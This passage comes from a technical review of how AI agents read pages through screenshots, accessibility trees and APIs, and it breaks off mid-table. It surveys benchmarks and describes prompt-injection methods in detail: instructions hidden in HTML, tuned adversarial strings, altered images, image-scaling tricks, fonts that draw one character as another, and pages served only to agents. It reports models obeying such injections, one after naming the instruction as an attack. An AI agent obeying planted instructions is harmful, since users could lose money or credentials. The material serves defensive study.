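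Bugs in the fixed code cause other mismatches. Of the 335 failures that Shao and colleagues confirmed, 88 began with an observation that was missing, wrong, stale or incomplete. One desktop agent always reported a screen size of 1920 by 1080 to the model, whatever the real size. Another left its own transparent status window on top of WhatsApp. The screenshot showed the Send button, but the status window received the click and the message never went out. In 119 of the 335 cases, the agent did the wrong thing and no error stopped it. These are counts of faults found in programs, so they don't measure how often agents fail in daily use.

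A *ghost element* appears in the structure but not on the screen. The best-known figures come from *Learning to Denoise Raw Mobile UI Layouts for Improving Datasets at Scale* (Li, Baechler and colleagues, 2022). To create its dataset, CLAY, fifteen workers compared 59,555 Android screens with Android's own tree of each screen's elements. They marked at least one element as invalid on 22,273 screens, or 37.4%. There was about one invalid element for every eight valid ones.

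The share of screens with true ghosts is probably lower than 37.4%, because "invalid" also covers boxes that only partly match the visible object and greyed-out controls behind a dialog. But Li and colleagues had already removed every element that Android marked as invisible, so the invalid elements in CLAY are ones that this filter missed. Agent software often applies a similar filter. For example, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes code that drops elements the browser reports as off-screen, hidden or covered. The screens in CLAY come from a collection published in 2017, so current apps may have different rates.

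A label can also be present but disagree with the screen. A developer might give a button that reads "Pay now" the accessible name "Submit invoice form". In other cases the accessibility tree lacks a value that the screen shows. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP. The tree did not include the new value, so the agent needed a screenshot to confirm the entry.

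### Changing one channel at a time

A July 2026 study measured whether models follow the page structure or the screen when the two conflict. It used 735 probes, each a question about one element on a web page, phone screen or desktop program. Each probe offered two answers, one of which matched the pixels. Fixed code shuffled the options and compared the model's choice with the correct string, so no model judged the results.

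The researchers first gave the model only the screenshot, to see whether it could read the element. They then gave it the same screenshot with a structured description that had the true value replaced. In one probe, a link was labeled "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the altered description.

Their main measure, the *Perception-Fusion Gap* (PFG), ignores probes that the model could not read in the first place. If C is the set of probes the model answered correctly from the image alone, then

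PFG = (1/|C|) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = bᵢ], summed over the probes i in C,

where ŷᵢ is the model's answer when the sources conflict and bᵢ is the false value in the structure. The bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose a model reads the account number correctly on eight of ten invoices. After the researchers add a conflicting page structure, it gives the structure's number for six of the ten, including the two it had misread. The gap covers only the eight invoices it first read correctly, and it switched on four of those, so the gap is 4/8, or 0.5.

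The table shows the gap for web text and the results from two sets of conflicts that the researchers did not edit. They ran the OpenAI models on only part of the benchmark.

| Model | Perception-Fusion Gap, edited web text | Gave the outdated value, live pages | Reported an absent element as visible, phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 | 38% | 99% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.45 | 45% | 75% |
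| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.57 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.71 | 76% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 88% | 94% |

Poor reading does not explain the gap. The researchers repeated the test on the four open models with the image cropped tightly around the element. The models read 91% to 93% of these crops correctly, and counting only the probes they read correctly changed the gap by at most 0.06.

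People rarely made the same mistake. Two annotators saw the screenshot and the altered structure for 120 probes and chose the structure's value 3% of the time, while the models did so on 30% to 79% of conflicts. Most of the annotators' other failures were refusals to answer when the image was too small to read. The comparison may favour people, because they were apparently asked to pick the value on the screen, whereas the models' prompt did not say which source to trust.

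### Conflicts that nobody edited

The researchers also collected 225 conflicts from 38 live websites and scored the 182 that two annotators could confirm. In 140 of these, a descriptive label in the page's code differed from the visible text. The models followed the page structure in these cases at most 8% of the time.

The other 42 were stale values. The software saved the page structure, waited, and then took the screenshot, and in between a clock, counter or price ticker had changed. The four open models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of these cases. An old price or account number looks just like a current one, whereas a descriptive label usually doesn't look like an answer to the question.

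These 42 probes come from only 11 sites, so the percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval starts at 75% for the most affected model and at 25% for the least affected. The software always took the screenshot last, so the image was always newer than the page structure. In an agent that takes its screenshot first, the structure would be newer, and a model that followed it would be right. The result is therefore evidence that models tend to follow text, not that they tend to follow older information. If the software recorded when it captured each source, ordinary code could determine which was newer.

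To test ghost elements on phones, the researchers took 250 elements that CLAY marked as invalid. Two people checked the screens and agreed that 114 of the elements were absent. Given both the screenshot and the structure, three of the four open models reported most of these 114 as visible. Some of the errors came from weak vision, since the models identified between 45% and 77% of the missing elements from the screenshot alone. But adding the structure also reversed correct answers. InternVL3-8B identified 88 of the missing elements from the screenshot alone, then reported 93% of those 88 as visible when the structure was added.

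Qwen3-VL-30B reversed only 2% of its correct answers on ghost elements, but it had one of the largest gaps on web text. It did better than the smaller Qwen model on the first kind of conflict and worse on the second, so a larger model won't necessarily solve both.

### Removing the conflicting value

Because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an open model, the researchers could alter its internal input. On web-text probes where the model had followed the structure, they blanked the vectors for the tokens that spelled the false value and left the rest of the structure in place. The model returned to the on-screen value in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when they blanked the same number of random tokens from the structure. The corresponding figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B.

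Much of the effect on web text therefore comes from one copied string, not from the presence of a long structured description. This does not explain the results on desktop graphics, where the models had to say whether a toolbar element was an icon or a text label, and blanking the false value changed only 5% of the answers.

The researchers could not access GPT-5.4's internals, so they edited its prompt. When they deleted the false value but kept the text around it, the share of web-text answers that followed the structure fell from 55% to 14%. Shortening the structure or changing its format made almost no difference.

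Models relied on the image more when the question was not about text. When asked what kind of control appeared on a phone screen, such as an icon or a switch, five general-purpose models followed the pixels in 80% to 98% of conflicts. Two others did so in only about 40% each: GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, and OS-Atlas-7B, which its developers had trained to act on lists of elements. The study infers that training a model to use structure teaches it to favor structure over pixels, but one such model is weak evidence for that.

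A reverse test with 180 probes showed that ignoring the structure would be a poor remedy. The researchers blurred the element until it was unreadable and kept the structure correct. With the blurred image alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 54% of the time and InternVL3-8B 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the correct structure added, they reached 95% and 100%. With the blurred image and a false structure, they repeated the false value 84% and 92% of the time. Relying on the structure therefore makes sense when the image is unreadable, but the models also do so when the image is readable.

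### Coordinates, indexes and labels

The researchers tested whether such errors affect what an agent does. They used an Android emulator and MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks run in a real browser. The agent received a screenshot and a numbered list of elements with their text and positions, and had to click the element with a given label. In the conflict condition, they swapped the target's text with another element's text in the list and changed nothing else.

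On Northfield's page, the list might then pair the words "Download invoice" with the position of a "Dispute invoice" button. A model that chooses from the list would pick the wrong entry, and fixed code would click that entry's position as instructed. Three open models that named their target by its number in the list clicked the wrongly named element in 80% to 100% of these tests. They made errors in at most 5% of tests when the list and the screen agreed.

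The way the model named its target had a large effect. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 256 Android probes, with only the answer format changed.

| Answer format | Followed the swapped text | Any wrong action, text swapped | Any wrong action, no conflict | Acted on an element not on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | 11% | 50% | 43% | 84% |
| Element ID | 64% | 84% | 12% | 94% |
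| Number in the list | 90% | 95% | 4% | 95% |
| Text label | 98% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

A label or list number refers to an entry in the structure, so an error in that entry causes a wrong click. Coordinates refer to a place in the image, so the model can bypass the swapped text. But this model missed 43% of targets when giving coordinates, even without a conflict. UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, which specialise in giving coordinates, did better. They followed the swapped text in 2% to 7% of tests, although their total error rate under conflict was between 5% and 36%.

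Answering in coordinates did not help with an element that existed only in the structure. For the last column, the researchers added an entry to the list with no counterpart on the screen and asked the agent to act on its label. When told to answer in coordinates, OS-Atlas-7B acted on the nonexistent element every time. In the swap test, the model could find the requested words somewhere in the image, but here they were only in the list. The list also gives positions, so the model could probably take coordinates from it without finding anything in the image.

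A model's stated reading also doesn't reliably predict its next action. The researchers compared what GPT-5.4 said it saw with what it clicked in 120 conflicts. It clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when it had stated the structure's value, and 26% of the time when it had stated the value on the screen. In the remaining cases, it reported that it could not find the target. An auditor who finds a correct reading in the log therefore can't assume the model based its click on that reading.

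### One wrong first step

An agent that misreads one screen might recover when it sees the next. To test this, the researchers ran each of three open models through 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. When the list and the screen always agreed, the models completed 77% to 86% of the episodes. When the researchers swapped the text at the first step and kept every later observation accurate, the models completed 21% to 29%.

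Whether agents recovered from a wrong first click depended on the length of the task. When the task normally took one click, they still succeeded in 41% to 63% of episodes. When it took two or more, they succeeded in at most 3%. The wrong click had changed the page, and agents did not find their way back even when they observed the changed page accurately.

The result may not apply to every kind of work. Nearly half the episodes involved clicking buttons in a set order, where a wrong first click may be impossible to undo. An agent that opens the wrong Northfield invoice can go back to the list if it notices, but if it sends a payment to the wrong account, later observations may come too late to correct the mistake.

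### Which remedies change the action

Fixed code can catch some stale observations. Before each action in *Hybrid Computer Use*, code checks that the chosen element still exists and is the same one the model saw. For a click at a coordinate, it checks that the windows have not moved or changed order since the last screenshot. If a check fails, the code blocks the action and returns fresh evidence or asks the agent to look again. In tests with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to the desktop tools ended in a stale-state error, which excludes any stale states the code missed. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the coordinate check compares windows but not their contents, so a new account number inside an unmoved window would not trigger it.

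The July study compared three remedies with no remedy, using the same action probes. The first is a prompt that tells the model to prioritize the pixels. The second crops the chosen element from the screenshot, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and blocks the click if it does not. This resembles the evidence certificates discussed later. The third, the *consistency gate*, makes the same check, but if the check fails, it searches the other elements for one whose pixels show the target.

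The next table shows the range across four open models on MiniWoB++. A stale node is an entry left in the page structure after its element has disappeared from the screen.

| Remedy | Clicked the wrongly named element, text swapped | Any failure, text swapped | Clicked a stale node | Any failure, stale node | Extra model queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 69–95% | 76–99% | 0 |
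| Pixel-priority prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% | 63–95% | 73–99% | 0 |
| Check and block | 22–38% | 96–100% | 0% | 79–99% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 3–7% | 46–66% | 1.8–2.0 |

When GPT-5.4 only had to answer a question, a similar prompt telling it that the screenshot was the authoritative source reduced its Perception-Fusion Gap on web text from 0.51 to 0.05. Prompting had almost no effect on actions because the models tested still had to name an entry in the altered list. The two results come from different models, since the action test used only open models, but the tests of answer format also support this explanation.

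Checking and blocking prevented many wrong clicks but did not complete the task. It refused 59% to 77% of actions when the text was swapped. It also blocked some correct actions when there was no conflict, raising the error rate to as much as 48% on Android. For a payment, a refusal is still much better than a wrong click, because a person can step in.

The consistency gate was the only remedy that reduced both wrong clicks and total failures, although more than half of the swapped-text tasks still failed. It did worse on crowded Android screens, where it needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action and the models still clicked the wrongly named element in 55% to 77% of tests. Code makes the crops, but a model judges them, so the gate's decision can vary between runs. The gate also relies on the positions in the page structure, so if those are wrong, the crops show the wrong part of the screen.

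### How far the results extend

The strongest results come from open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The study's only closed models were three from OpenAI, which the researchers accessed in June 2026 by alias, not by exact version. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The study also defines what the pixels show as correct. That is reasonable for a question about what is on the screen, but an agent may need a fact that the screen shows badly or not at all. If a narrow column cut Northfield's account number to "603819…", the full number in the DOM would be better evidence.

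Related experiments suggest that models do not always favour text. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired images with false captions and found that some models leaned towards the caption and others towards the image. InternVL3 favoured the image in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), a November study of conflicts between images and retrieved documents, although an InternVL3 model had the largest gap in the July study. The tasks differ, so a model's preference in one may not predict its preference in another.

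*The Illusion of Grounding* also identifies a possible flaw in tests like these. A model that repeats the text's claim may find that answer more likely whatever its source. When the researchers swapped the answers in the image and the text, 28% to 41% of the pairs showed this preference. A test in only one direction would have counted these as cases of following the text. The preference is an unlikely explanation for much of the web-text effect in the July study, because blanking the false value often restored the correct answer.

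*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results by separating the strength of the evidence in each source from the weight the model gives that source. A model can give more weight to images and still follow the text if the text is much clearer. This might apply to account numbers, since eight digits are unambiguous in a structured description but may be small or blurred in a screenshot.

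*SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test that included more recent models but a different kind of conflict. Its 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to work out where photographs were taken. Replacing the words on signs with references to other places raised the median error from 282 to 1,347 kilometres, and every model's guesses moved, on average, towards the false location. The misleading words were part of the image, so the result shows that text can outweigh other visual evidence, but it doesn't show that these models would trust a page's structure over its screenshot.

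Giving a model both sources can still help a great deal on ordinary tasks. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of iPhone tasks, adding structured data to the screenshots raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 26% to 52%. GPT-5.4, which had a gap of 0.51 in the July study, improved from 20% to 40%.

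## Hostile content aimed at each way of reading

Delays or bugs can make the page structure and the screen disagree. An attacker can also make them disagree on purpose, or put the same message in both. Text hidden in the code of Northfield's page would reach an agent that reads the code, while an altered image would reach one that looks at the screen.

The attacker may want the model to follow an instruction, such as to click a link, or only to believe a false account number.

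### Which attacks reach which reader

| Hostile content | Reaches a reader of page structure? | Reaches a reader of screenshots? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in response headers, comments or metadata | Only if it receives the raw response or HTML | No |
| Page text too faint, small or covered for people to notice | Usually | Usually not, although a model may read faint text |
| Visible pop-ups, messages and reviews | Yes | Yes |
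| An altered image | No | Yes |
| Image text that appears when software shrinks the picture | No | Yes |
| A font that draws one character as another | Yes, as the stored character | Yes, as the displayed character |
| A different page for agents | Yes | Yes |

Many attacks leave traces in more than one place. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for injection detectors, lists the observations that each known attack contaminates, and several attacks affect the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the raw HTML at once. In one class of attack, code in the page alters the pixels the browser draws. The altered pixels trigger the agent's action, but the code is in the HTML, so an investigator who saved only screenshots could miss the cause.

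### What is already on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measures how common injections are outside the laboratory. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

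About 87% of these were invisible to people. Most were in places a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (the lines of information a server sends with a page). Others were in the page's text but hidden by its styling. The researchers found only 236 that a visitor could see. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked.

How an injection is hidden affects whether an extractor picks it up. Among injections in the page's text, the most common methods were low contrast with the background (2,397 cases), covering the text with another element (1,860) and placing it outside the visible area (1,802). Only 281 used the style settings that tell a browser not to show an element. Browsers leave those elements out of the accessibility tree, but they normally keep text that is faint, tiny or covered, because colour and size make no difference to a screen reader.

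The 87% figure may be slightly too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum for accessible design. People can still read some text below that level, and a vision-language model might too.

Few of the injections seem to have been intended for theft. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and about 78% were in content from the site's own operator. More than half of all injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for random or repetitive output. In 4,093 cases the aim was to prevent the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work, and in 3,096 it was to make AI systems reveal themselves.

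An agent visiting ordinary pages is therefore much more likely to find text aimed at scrapers than an attempt at theft. But a keyword search misses disguised instructions, text in most other languages, text inside images, and pages that a site shows only to agents. A criminal targeting Northfield's customers would also have little reason to use a well-known phrase.

### The same injections in four page formats

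Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow these injections. They chose 100 pages, each with a different injection, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. A person checked every answer.

| Page format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
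| Playwright snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to lost context. HTML can show that an instruction comes from a comment or has the same colour as the background. Once a program removes the markup, the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

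The low figures for HTML and raw responses are misleading because these formats are long and often exceeded a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. When this happened, the model could neither follow the injection nor read the invoice. Excluding these trials raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

Even these corrected rates are probably too low. Small models failed most often and were also the most likely to follow an injection, doing so in 8% of plain-text trials compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The remaining trials therefore come disproportionately from models that are harder to deceive. The Playwright snapshot is better evidence that structure helps, because it had a low rate and few failures.

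Only the raw response includes headers, which contained about half of the injections in the survey. Some of the sampled instructions may therefore never have reached the models in the other formats, which would make the rates for those formats too low as well.

Closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of their trials, and small open models did so in 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

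Summarising may also be an unusually safe task. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, tested an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro on an inbox that contained malicious messages. It attempted the attacker's task in 97% of runs when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user had asked for a summary. This may be because an instruction to send something fits better with a task that already involves writing messages. The web survey's rates therefore can't be used to predict how often an agent that fills in forms or makes payments would obey an injection.

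### Attacks through the accessibility tree

*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, July 2025) describes an attack on an agent that read pages only through the accessibility tree. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers used a search program rather than writing a persuasive message. The program adjusted a string of characters until the model was very likely to respond with an action they had chosen, such as clicking an advertisement. To do this, it needed access to the model's internal calculations.

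For each of five real websites, the researchers tuned one string on 25 tasks and tested it on 200 others. Each string produced the chosen action in at least 83% of its tests. Some failures involved requests with one obvious action, such as clicking the logo to return to the home page. In others, the model began by writing out its reasoning. In another test, a string tuned on eight login pages made the agent give away a username, a password or both on 6 of 11 new pages.

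The extractor worked correctly. The string was in the page, so the accessibility tree included it, and a replay of the extraction would return the same text. An auditor could find the string by searching the saved tree, but might see only meaningless characters and not recognize it as an instruction.

The strings had no effect on two other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so an attacker would have to know which model an agent uses or tune the string on several models at once. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of the danger to agents that use closed models.

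Attacks written in ordinary language work on more models. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) put persuasive messages in reviews, profiles and other user-editable parts of copies of six popular sites. Some messages were written as if from an administrator, and others claimed that previous users had completed the same step. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Six models reading the accessibility tree did so in 25% of runs on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

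The researchers also tested whether adding screenshots changed the result, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. The attack succeeded in 9 of 104 runs (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with the tree and screenshots. The difference was not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the two ways of reading are equally safe. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from a reduction of about 6 percentage points to an increase of about 10. Both versions of the agent also received the tree, so the comparison doesn't cover an agent that has only screenshots. Either version completed only about a tenth of its ordinary tasks.

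The wording made a larger difference. On one calendar task, the average success rate across the six models rose from 3.3% to 18.6% when the researchers rewrote up to a fifth of each message to mention what the user had asked for. The type of control also mattered. In a direct comparison on an email task, buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, while links succeeded in 6% to 9%.

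### Messages that anyone can see

Visible text normally reaches both agents that read screenshots and agents that read page structure, because the browser draws it on the screen and also keeps it in the page structure. *VPI-Bench* contains 306 pages with visible hostile messages, shown as pop-ups, chat messages or emails. The attacker's tasks include deleting files and uploading private documents. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and can control the whole machine, and up to 100% of the time against browser agents, which also use page structure.

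The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the only model tested in both settings, are mixed, although the two figures seem to suggest that screenshots are safer.

| Platform | Attack success, computer-use agent | Attack success, browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100.0% |
| Booking | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

The computer-use agent was safer than the browser agents on the three sites with pop-ups, about equal on email and more vulnerable on Messenger. Anthropic had given it extra protection against injection, which the browser agents lacked, and Cao and colleagues attribute its lower rates to that protection. The two kinds of agent also faced different sets of malicious tasks. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the reading method and how much from the defences and the tasks.

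In the November study *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed the same pop-ups to two agents, both using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The pop-ups looked like routine requests, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the agent that had only screenshots and 89.3% of runs against the one that also had a list of page elements.

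The similar rates are unsurprising because the pop-up's message reached both agents only through the screenshot. Adding a structured list did little to protect this agent from a visible message, but the study did not test whether the same message is more persuasive as text than as pixels.

The browser agent's list gave each element's number, role and label, but it also left out the most useful evidence, the destination of each link. The pop-up's button led to an address that the attacker controlled, which was in the page's HTML but not in the screenshot. If the extractor had kept that address, fixed code could have blocked any site that the task did not require.

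Zhang and colleagues then let an attacker adjust the pop-ups to evade each of ten defences for the screenshot agent and eleven for the browser agent. The adjusted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against each agent. When SnapGuard, a detector that reads only screenshots, protected the screenshot agent, the original attack succeeded 24% of the time and the adjusted attack 78%. The researchers also retrained WARD, a detector that can use both the HTML and the screenshot, on the original pop-ups. It then stopped all of them, but it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the browser agent.

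### Images that affect only models that see

Some attacks change only the pixels of an image. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider a dishonest advertiser who controls one picture on a trustworthy page but can't change the page's code. They made small changes to a region of about 300 by 300 pixels so that a model would choose the advertiser's action instead of the user's. The picture contained no written instruction and still looked like an ordinary advertisement or product image.

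In tests on 163 web tasks with small open models, the altered picture changed the agent's proposed action in 95% to 98.5% of cases. Written instructions in the same region succeeded in only 16% to 44%. An extractor would pass along the picture's label or web address, not the altered pixels. This attack therefore wouldn't affect an agent that relied only on page structure, but it could affect one like FillApp's, which uses a vision model when the accessibility tree lacks information.

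Page structure gave some protection even after the model had seen the screenshot. Four of the tests used SeeAct, an agent that first describes an action from the screenshot and then uses the page's HTML to find the matching element. With Llama 3.2 11B, the attack's success rate fell from 95% at the first step to 70% at the second. With the other three models, it fell by at most about 5 percentage points.

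The attacker needs full access to the model, as with the tuned strings, and preparing one picture took about an hour. Dai and colleagues leave attacks on closed models to future work. They also showed 30 people pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from an older attack, and asked which looked malicious. People chose MIRAGE 8 times according to the paper's text, but the counts in its table add up to 22 of 300. Because both screenshots in each pair came from attacks, either figure shows only that MIRAGE looked less suspicious than the older attacks.

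Simpler image attacks need no access to the model. In October 2025, the browser company Brave reported that faint text in a screenshot could pass instructions to Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to the security researcher Olejnik, the attack begins when a user takes a screenshot of a page and asks the assistant about it. OCR then extracts text that the user could barely see, and the assistant treats it as a request from the user. The page needs no malicious code.

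An image can also look harmless until software shrinks it. Resizing combines neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can hide words that become readable only in the smaller copy. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes using this method to extract users' data from several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. The user saw the original image, while the model received the smaller one.

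An audit record that contains only the original image would not show this attack. If an agent shrinks Northfield's invoice before reading it, its software should save both the original and the exact copy it sends to the model. Resizing is usually deterministic, so an investigator with the original and the same version of the resizing code could also recreate the smaller copy.

### Fonts and pages made for agents

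A font can make the displayed text differ from the extracted text without hiding anything. Computers store each character as a number, and a font determines which shape to draw for it. Websites can supply their own fonts, so a dishonest site could apply a font that draws 8 as 6 to only the first digit of an account number. A person or a screenshot agent would see 60381945, while an extractor would return 80381945. The site could make either number the false one.

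The same trick can disguise an instruction as harmless text, or make harmless text look like nonsense to a parser. Comparing the stored characters with a reading of the screenshot could reveal it, but replaying the extraction would not, because the stored characters would be the same every time. PDF files carry the same risk, because they can contain their own fonts and a separate record of which characters each font's shapes represent.

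A website can also deceive both kinds of reader by sending agents a different page, if it can recognise them. Kang and colleagues recorded the network traffic and on-page behaviour of six agent systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on a test website. From these records, a simple classifier distinguished the agents from one another, from people and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy.

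Many of the signs were unrelated to how the agent read the page. In 89% of its requests, the agent Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser would not produce. Other signs came from mouse movements and keystrokes. The perfect score comes from a controlled test in which every visitor had the same instructions, so accuracy on ordinary sites would probably be lower. Identification was also much less reliable early in a visit, with an F1 score just above 60% after three requests.

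Kang and colleagues report that some websites already send misleading content to bots they detect. If Northfield's page had been altered in this way, a screenshot agent and a DOM agent would both receive the false account number, so comparing their readings would reveal no conflict. An auditor who later opened the page in an ordinary browser would see the correct number. The best evidence would be the page the agent's software saved during the visit. Fetching the page again through a different browser and network connection might also expose the difference.

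### What an extractor can keep out

An extractor can pass persuasive text to the model, although the text can't persuade the extractor itself. The attacks in *TRAP* worked this way, even though the accessibility tree accurately represented the page.

Fixed code is also vulnerable, because a malformed file can exploit a bug in a parser to crash it, use up the computer's memory or, in the worst cases, run an attacker's program. In 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed a denial-of-service flaw in protobuf-python, a library that reads a common format for structured data. Screenshot agents share this risk, because browsers and image decoders also contain parsers. Once developers find such a bug, they can usually reproduce it and release a correction, but no comparable correction ensures that a model will never follow a persuasive sentence.

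An extractor can block instructions planted in a page if it passes on only narrow, typed fields. For an invoice, it might pass on an amount with two decimal places, a date, a currency from a short list and an account number of exactly eight digits. None of these fields has room for a sentence. If the page puts text in the account field, the code rejects the value and the agent stops.

The schema's types have to be strict, because a schema that accepts any string as an account number would also accept a paragraph. In *TRAP*, one attack replaced the location of a calendar event with a long message containing a link, and the injections averaged 787 characters. A length limit would have stopped that message, but a short instruction could still fit in a location field. Names, product descriptions, button labels and web addresses have the same problem because their normal contents vary so much.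 Most of an accessibility tree is such text, so the tree's structure alone does not keep instructions out.

Typed fields also protect the model only if it doesn't receive the rest of the page by another route. Designs that hide untrusted text from the model that plans the agent's actions depend on this separation. If a language model fills in the fields, hostile text can still influence that model, which might then output a valid account number that belongs to the attacker.

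Even a strict field filled by fixed code can contain a false value. If a criminal replaces 60381945 on Northfield's page with another eight-digit number, the new number passes every format check, and the agent can pay the wrong account without following any instruction from the page. To catch the change, the company's code would have to compare the number with a source the criminal doesn't control, such as the account used for earlier payments, and hold the payment until someone has called Northfield on a known phone number.

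## What each way of reading costs in capability, tokens and time

An agent usually uses fewer tokens and takes much less time when it calls an API than when it browses a website. Agents now complete most short tasks on a Linux desktop from screenshots alone, but on iPhones and Macs they still do much worse than people.

### Four ways to shop

In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers. They gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage, and ran each agent on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

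The browsing agent clicked links and filled in forms on the shops' websites. The RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) agent searched an index of text that a crawler had copied from those sites. The MCP agent called each shop's own API through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering functions to AI agents. The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in plain English and received data in a format that all four shops shared.

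The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree. The researchers had turned screenshots off because adding them lowered scores in an earlier test. The study therefore compares APIs and a search index with page structure, and it doesn't show how well an agent using screenshots would have done.

| Interface | F1 | Tasks fully completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
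| Browsing | 0.67 | 57% | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| RAG | 0.77 | 68% | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and all figures are averages over the four models. Browsing was slow and used many tokens mainly because it took 23 steps on average, at more than 10,000 tokens per step. The other agents typically sent two to six search queries.

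The APIs and the index helped most when the request was exact. On searches for a specific product, they scored between 0.90 and 0.92, compared with 0.77 for browsing. On vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard for working away from the office, browsing scored 0.63, slightly better than RAG (0.61) and MCP (0.59).

Only part of an API reading was deterministic in this study. The shops' search functions ranked products by embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent the meaning of a text, so the network influenced which products came back. Ordinary code then returned the products' fields, and a language model made the final choice, often badly. With MCP, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 together returned 330 wrong products and missed 99 right ones.

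An API doesn't always save tokens. On tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out, GPT-5 used 193,062 tokens with MCP and 182,320 when browsing. With MCP, each shop's API had its own function names and data format, and agents often had to look up a product's identifier before adding it to the cart. With NLWeb's shared format, GPT-5 used 83,333 tokens on the same tasks.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, found that presenting the same operations as MCP tools rather than typed commands affects performance. With MCP, Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower on simulated household tasks but 4.9 points higher on shopping.

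The RAG agent used the fewest tokens and the least time per task, but it read stored copies of pages. If Northfield had changed its bank account since the last crawl, the agent would get the old account number. The stored copies would, however, let an auditor see exactly what text the agent had searched.

### What a tree adds to a screenshot

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) tested how adding an accessibility tree affects a screenshot agent. They ran Agent S2, an open-source agent with GPT-4.1 as its main model, on one OSWorld task from each of nine applications, with a limit of 50 steps.

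| Application | Steps with screenshots | Screenshots and tree | Screenshots, tree and numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
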